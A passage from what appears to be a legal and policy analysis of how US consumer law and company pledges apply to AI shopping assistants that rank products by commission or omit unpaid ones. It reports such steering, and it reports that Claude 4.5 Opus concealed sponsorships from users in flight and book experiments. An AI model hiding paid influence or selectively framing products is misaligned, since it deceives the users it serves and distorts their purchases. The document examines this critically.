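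Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a representation or omission is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is *material*, meaning likely to affect their choice. It doesn't have to show that a particular consumer was deceived, as Free Press (2026) notes in a submission to the agency.

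The FTC's staff applied this test to search engines in 2002, after a consumer group complained about paid results. In a letter to search companies, the staff advised them to distinguish paid rankings clearly from other results. The staff also advised them to explain clearly any use of *paid inclusion*, where a site pays to be in the search engine's index without being promised a particular place. An assistant that considers only brands with a commission deal is running a form of paid inclusion, and it may omit Model B because the maker didn't pay.

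In 2013 FTC staff wrote to search companies again and said the same principles would apply to new forms of search. For example, a voice assistant that read out results should also disclose the advertising aloud. Staff letters don't have the force of law, but they make it hard for an operator to claim it couldn't have known what the FTC expects of a chatbot.

The LendEDU case of 2020 is the closest precedent for a hidden paid ranking. LendEDU ran a website comparing student loans and other financial products, and described its information as objective and unbiased. The FTC alleged that it sold higher rankings and ratings to companies that paid. LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000 and to stop misrepresenting how it ranked products. An assistant that sorts headphones by commission while promising impartial advice would be in almost the same position.

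The LendEDU case is a limited guide. It ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the FTC's theory, and LendEDU had explicitly claimed to be objective. If an operator never calls its assistant objective, the FTC would have to argue that the claim is implied, because people who ask for the best headphones for a train expect an answer chosen to suit them.

A practice is unfair under Section 5 if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. This test may fit omissions better than the deception test does, because shoppers can't avoid a loss they don't know about. The FTC has long held that a small harm to many people can be substantial, so for a $150 purchase the American test is easier to meet than the AI Act's. The FTC would still have to show an injury, though, and some buyers of Model A are just as happy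 with it as they would have been with Model B. The operator would also point out that commissions pay for a free service.

American law on defaults mainly protects people from charges they never agreed to. In 2016 a federal judge held Amazon liable for billing parents for in-app purchases their children made without permission. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act requires clear terms and express consent when a company treats a customer's silence as agreement to keep paying, as with a subscription that renews itself. Mufarrige (2026), in a speech for the FTC, describes the agency's enforcement of that law. These rules offer little help to a shopper who approves a single purchase of Model A, because that shopper has agreed to pay.

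### American proposals in 2026

A draft policy statement that the FTC published on 1 July 2026 could apply to commercial steering, although its main target is political. The *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) warns that companies may deceive users by steering an AI system in ways users would not reasonably expect. A presidential order had told the agency to address state laws that lead developers to alter their models' answers, and the draft singles out Colorado's AI law. But its reasoning covers "ideological or other objectives", according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), and earning a commission is an objective few users would expect.

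Under the draft, a company can avoid deception by being open about its system's aims, but only if the notice is prominent enough to change what users expect. A notice buried in the terms of service doesn't count, so a sentence about "commercial partners" on page 12 wouldn't be enough for the headphone operator.

How well the theory fits depends on which version the FTC pursues. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) summarises the concern as steering a model away from a correct answer. Since Models A and B are both reasonable purchases, the operator could truthfully say its assistant was accurate. A case about the undisclosed objective avoids this problem. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) supports the part of the draft about undisclosed objectives but criticises other parts.

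The digital-rights group EFF (2026) urged the FTC to withdraw the draft. It argues that the agency would end up judging which AI answers are accurate, violating the First Amendment's protection of speech, and that vague rules would let officials pressure developers. These objections are weaker against a case about hidden commissions. The FTC would need to show that money affected the ranking, which it could do without deciding which headphones are better.

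The *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (Magaziner, 2026), proposed in Congress, would require AI tools to disclose when a response contains sponsored content. This requirement would fit a paid recommendation of Model A better than a response that leaves out Model B.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

Companies have also made rules for themselves. OpenAI has promised to label ads and keep them from influencing ChatGPT's answers. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Markey, it also said in January 2026 that it would not show ads to users it believes are under 18 or place them near topics such as health and politics. If OpenAI keeps these promises, an advertiser can't pay to have Model A placed higher in an answer or Model B left out.

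The promises concern advertising in ChatGPT. They don't cover what another company may do when it builds a shopping assistant on an OpenAI model and writes its own system prompt. They also don't rule out preferences that come from training or the choice of product feeds.

One of Anthropic's two relevant policies covers its own service. In February 2026, the company said that Claude would carry no ads, that advertisers would not influence Claude's responses, and that Claude would not include product placements users hadn't asked for. It added that it would explain its reasons if it changed course.

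For companies that build on Claude, the more important document is the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, which describes how it wants the model to behave. A company may restrict Claude, for instance to the products in its own shop, but may not turn it against users. Whatever the company instructs, Claude should not manipulate users against their interests, for example with false urgency. It should tell them what it can't help with, even if it can't explain why, and it should refuse to help the company break consumer protection law. It should also not create false impressions through selective framing or technically true statements.

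That last rule probably goes further in practice than most consumer law, since it covers one-sided caveats about Model B without requiring proof that shoppers lost money. But the rule doesn't guarantee that Claude will follow it. Claude 4.5 Opus concealed sponsorships from users in the flight and book experiments, though Anthropic released that model about two months before it published the constitution, so later models may behave differently. The rule also can't stop an operator from removing Model B beforehand.

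Outsiders can check only some of whether companies follow these rules. *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, by the advertising industry body NAI, includes screenshots from May 2026 that show ChatGPT's ads labeled and outside the answer, but it can cite only OpenAI for the claim that ads don't influence the answer. An advertiser could partly test that claim by pausing its own campaign and checking whether ChatGPT recommends its product less often. If nothing changed, that would be reassuring about that one product, but it would reveal nothing about private deals or how ChatGPT chooses its sources.

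Researchers can test Anthropic's rules more directly, because anyone with a developer account can write a system prompt that favours a sponsor and see how Claude responds, but they can't see the instructions that real shops use. Even when users can't check a public promise, it has legal value in the United States, because if the company breaks it, the FTC can act against an explicit false claim, as it did with LendEDU.

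### Whether existing law is enough

Supporters of relying on existing law argue that its broad terms already cover most of this conduct. A 2024 European Commission review concluded that the EU's main consumer directives were still relevant and that their general principles had served a varied market well. Hidden paid ranking is illegal in the EU, and the LendEDU case suggests that the FTC can pursue it in the United States. They therefore want regulators to enforce current rules before legislators add new ones that may soon be outdated.

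The same review also found gaps and legal uncertainty, and the three acts in the headphone case show where these are. To prove an undisclosed paid ranking, a regulator needs the contract, the ranking rule and a screenshot without a label. To challenge a true but uneven description, it has to show that the whole answer misled people, although every sentence is correct. EU authorities can require a trader to back up factual claims, but that power is of little use when the claims are true. To prove an omission, the regulator has to establish what the assistant would have listed without the commission.

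DSA Observatory (2026) proposes widening the legal concept of a commercial practice to cover all the designs and influences that people meet online, and treating the exploitation of a "digital asymmetry" as a breach of the care a trader owes its customers. A regulator could then challenge how an operator uses its control over the list without first finding a misleading statement. But every assistant has more information about the market than its user does, which is why people use assistants. Legislators would have to define when an operator *exploits* that advantage, or companies wouldn't know which rankings were lawful.

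A narrower reform would leave the prohibitions unchanged and require operators to keep records of their ranking rules, commissions and the products they removed. Those records would make omission easier to prove under existing laws. They would also give regulators a way to start a case without a complaint, which they need because a shopper who never learned of Model B has no reason to complain.
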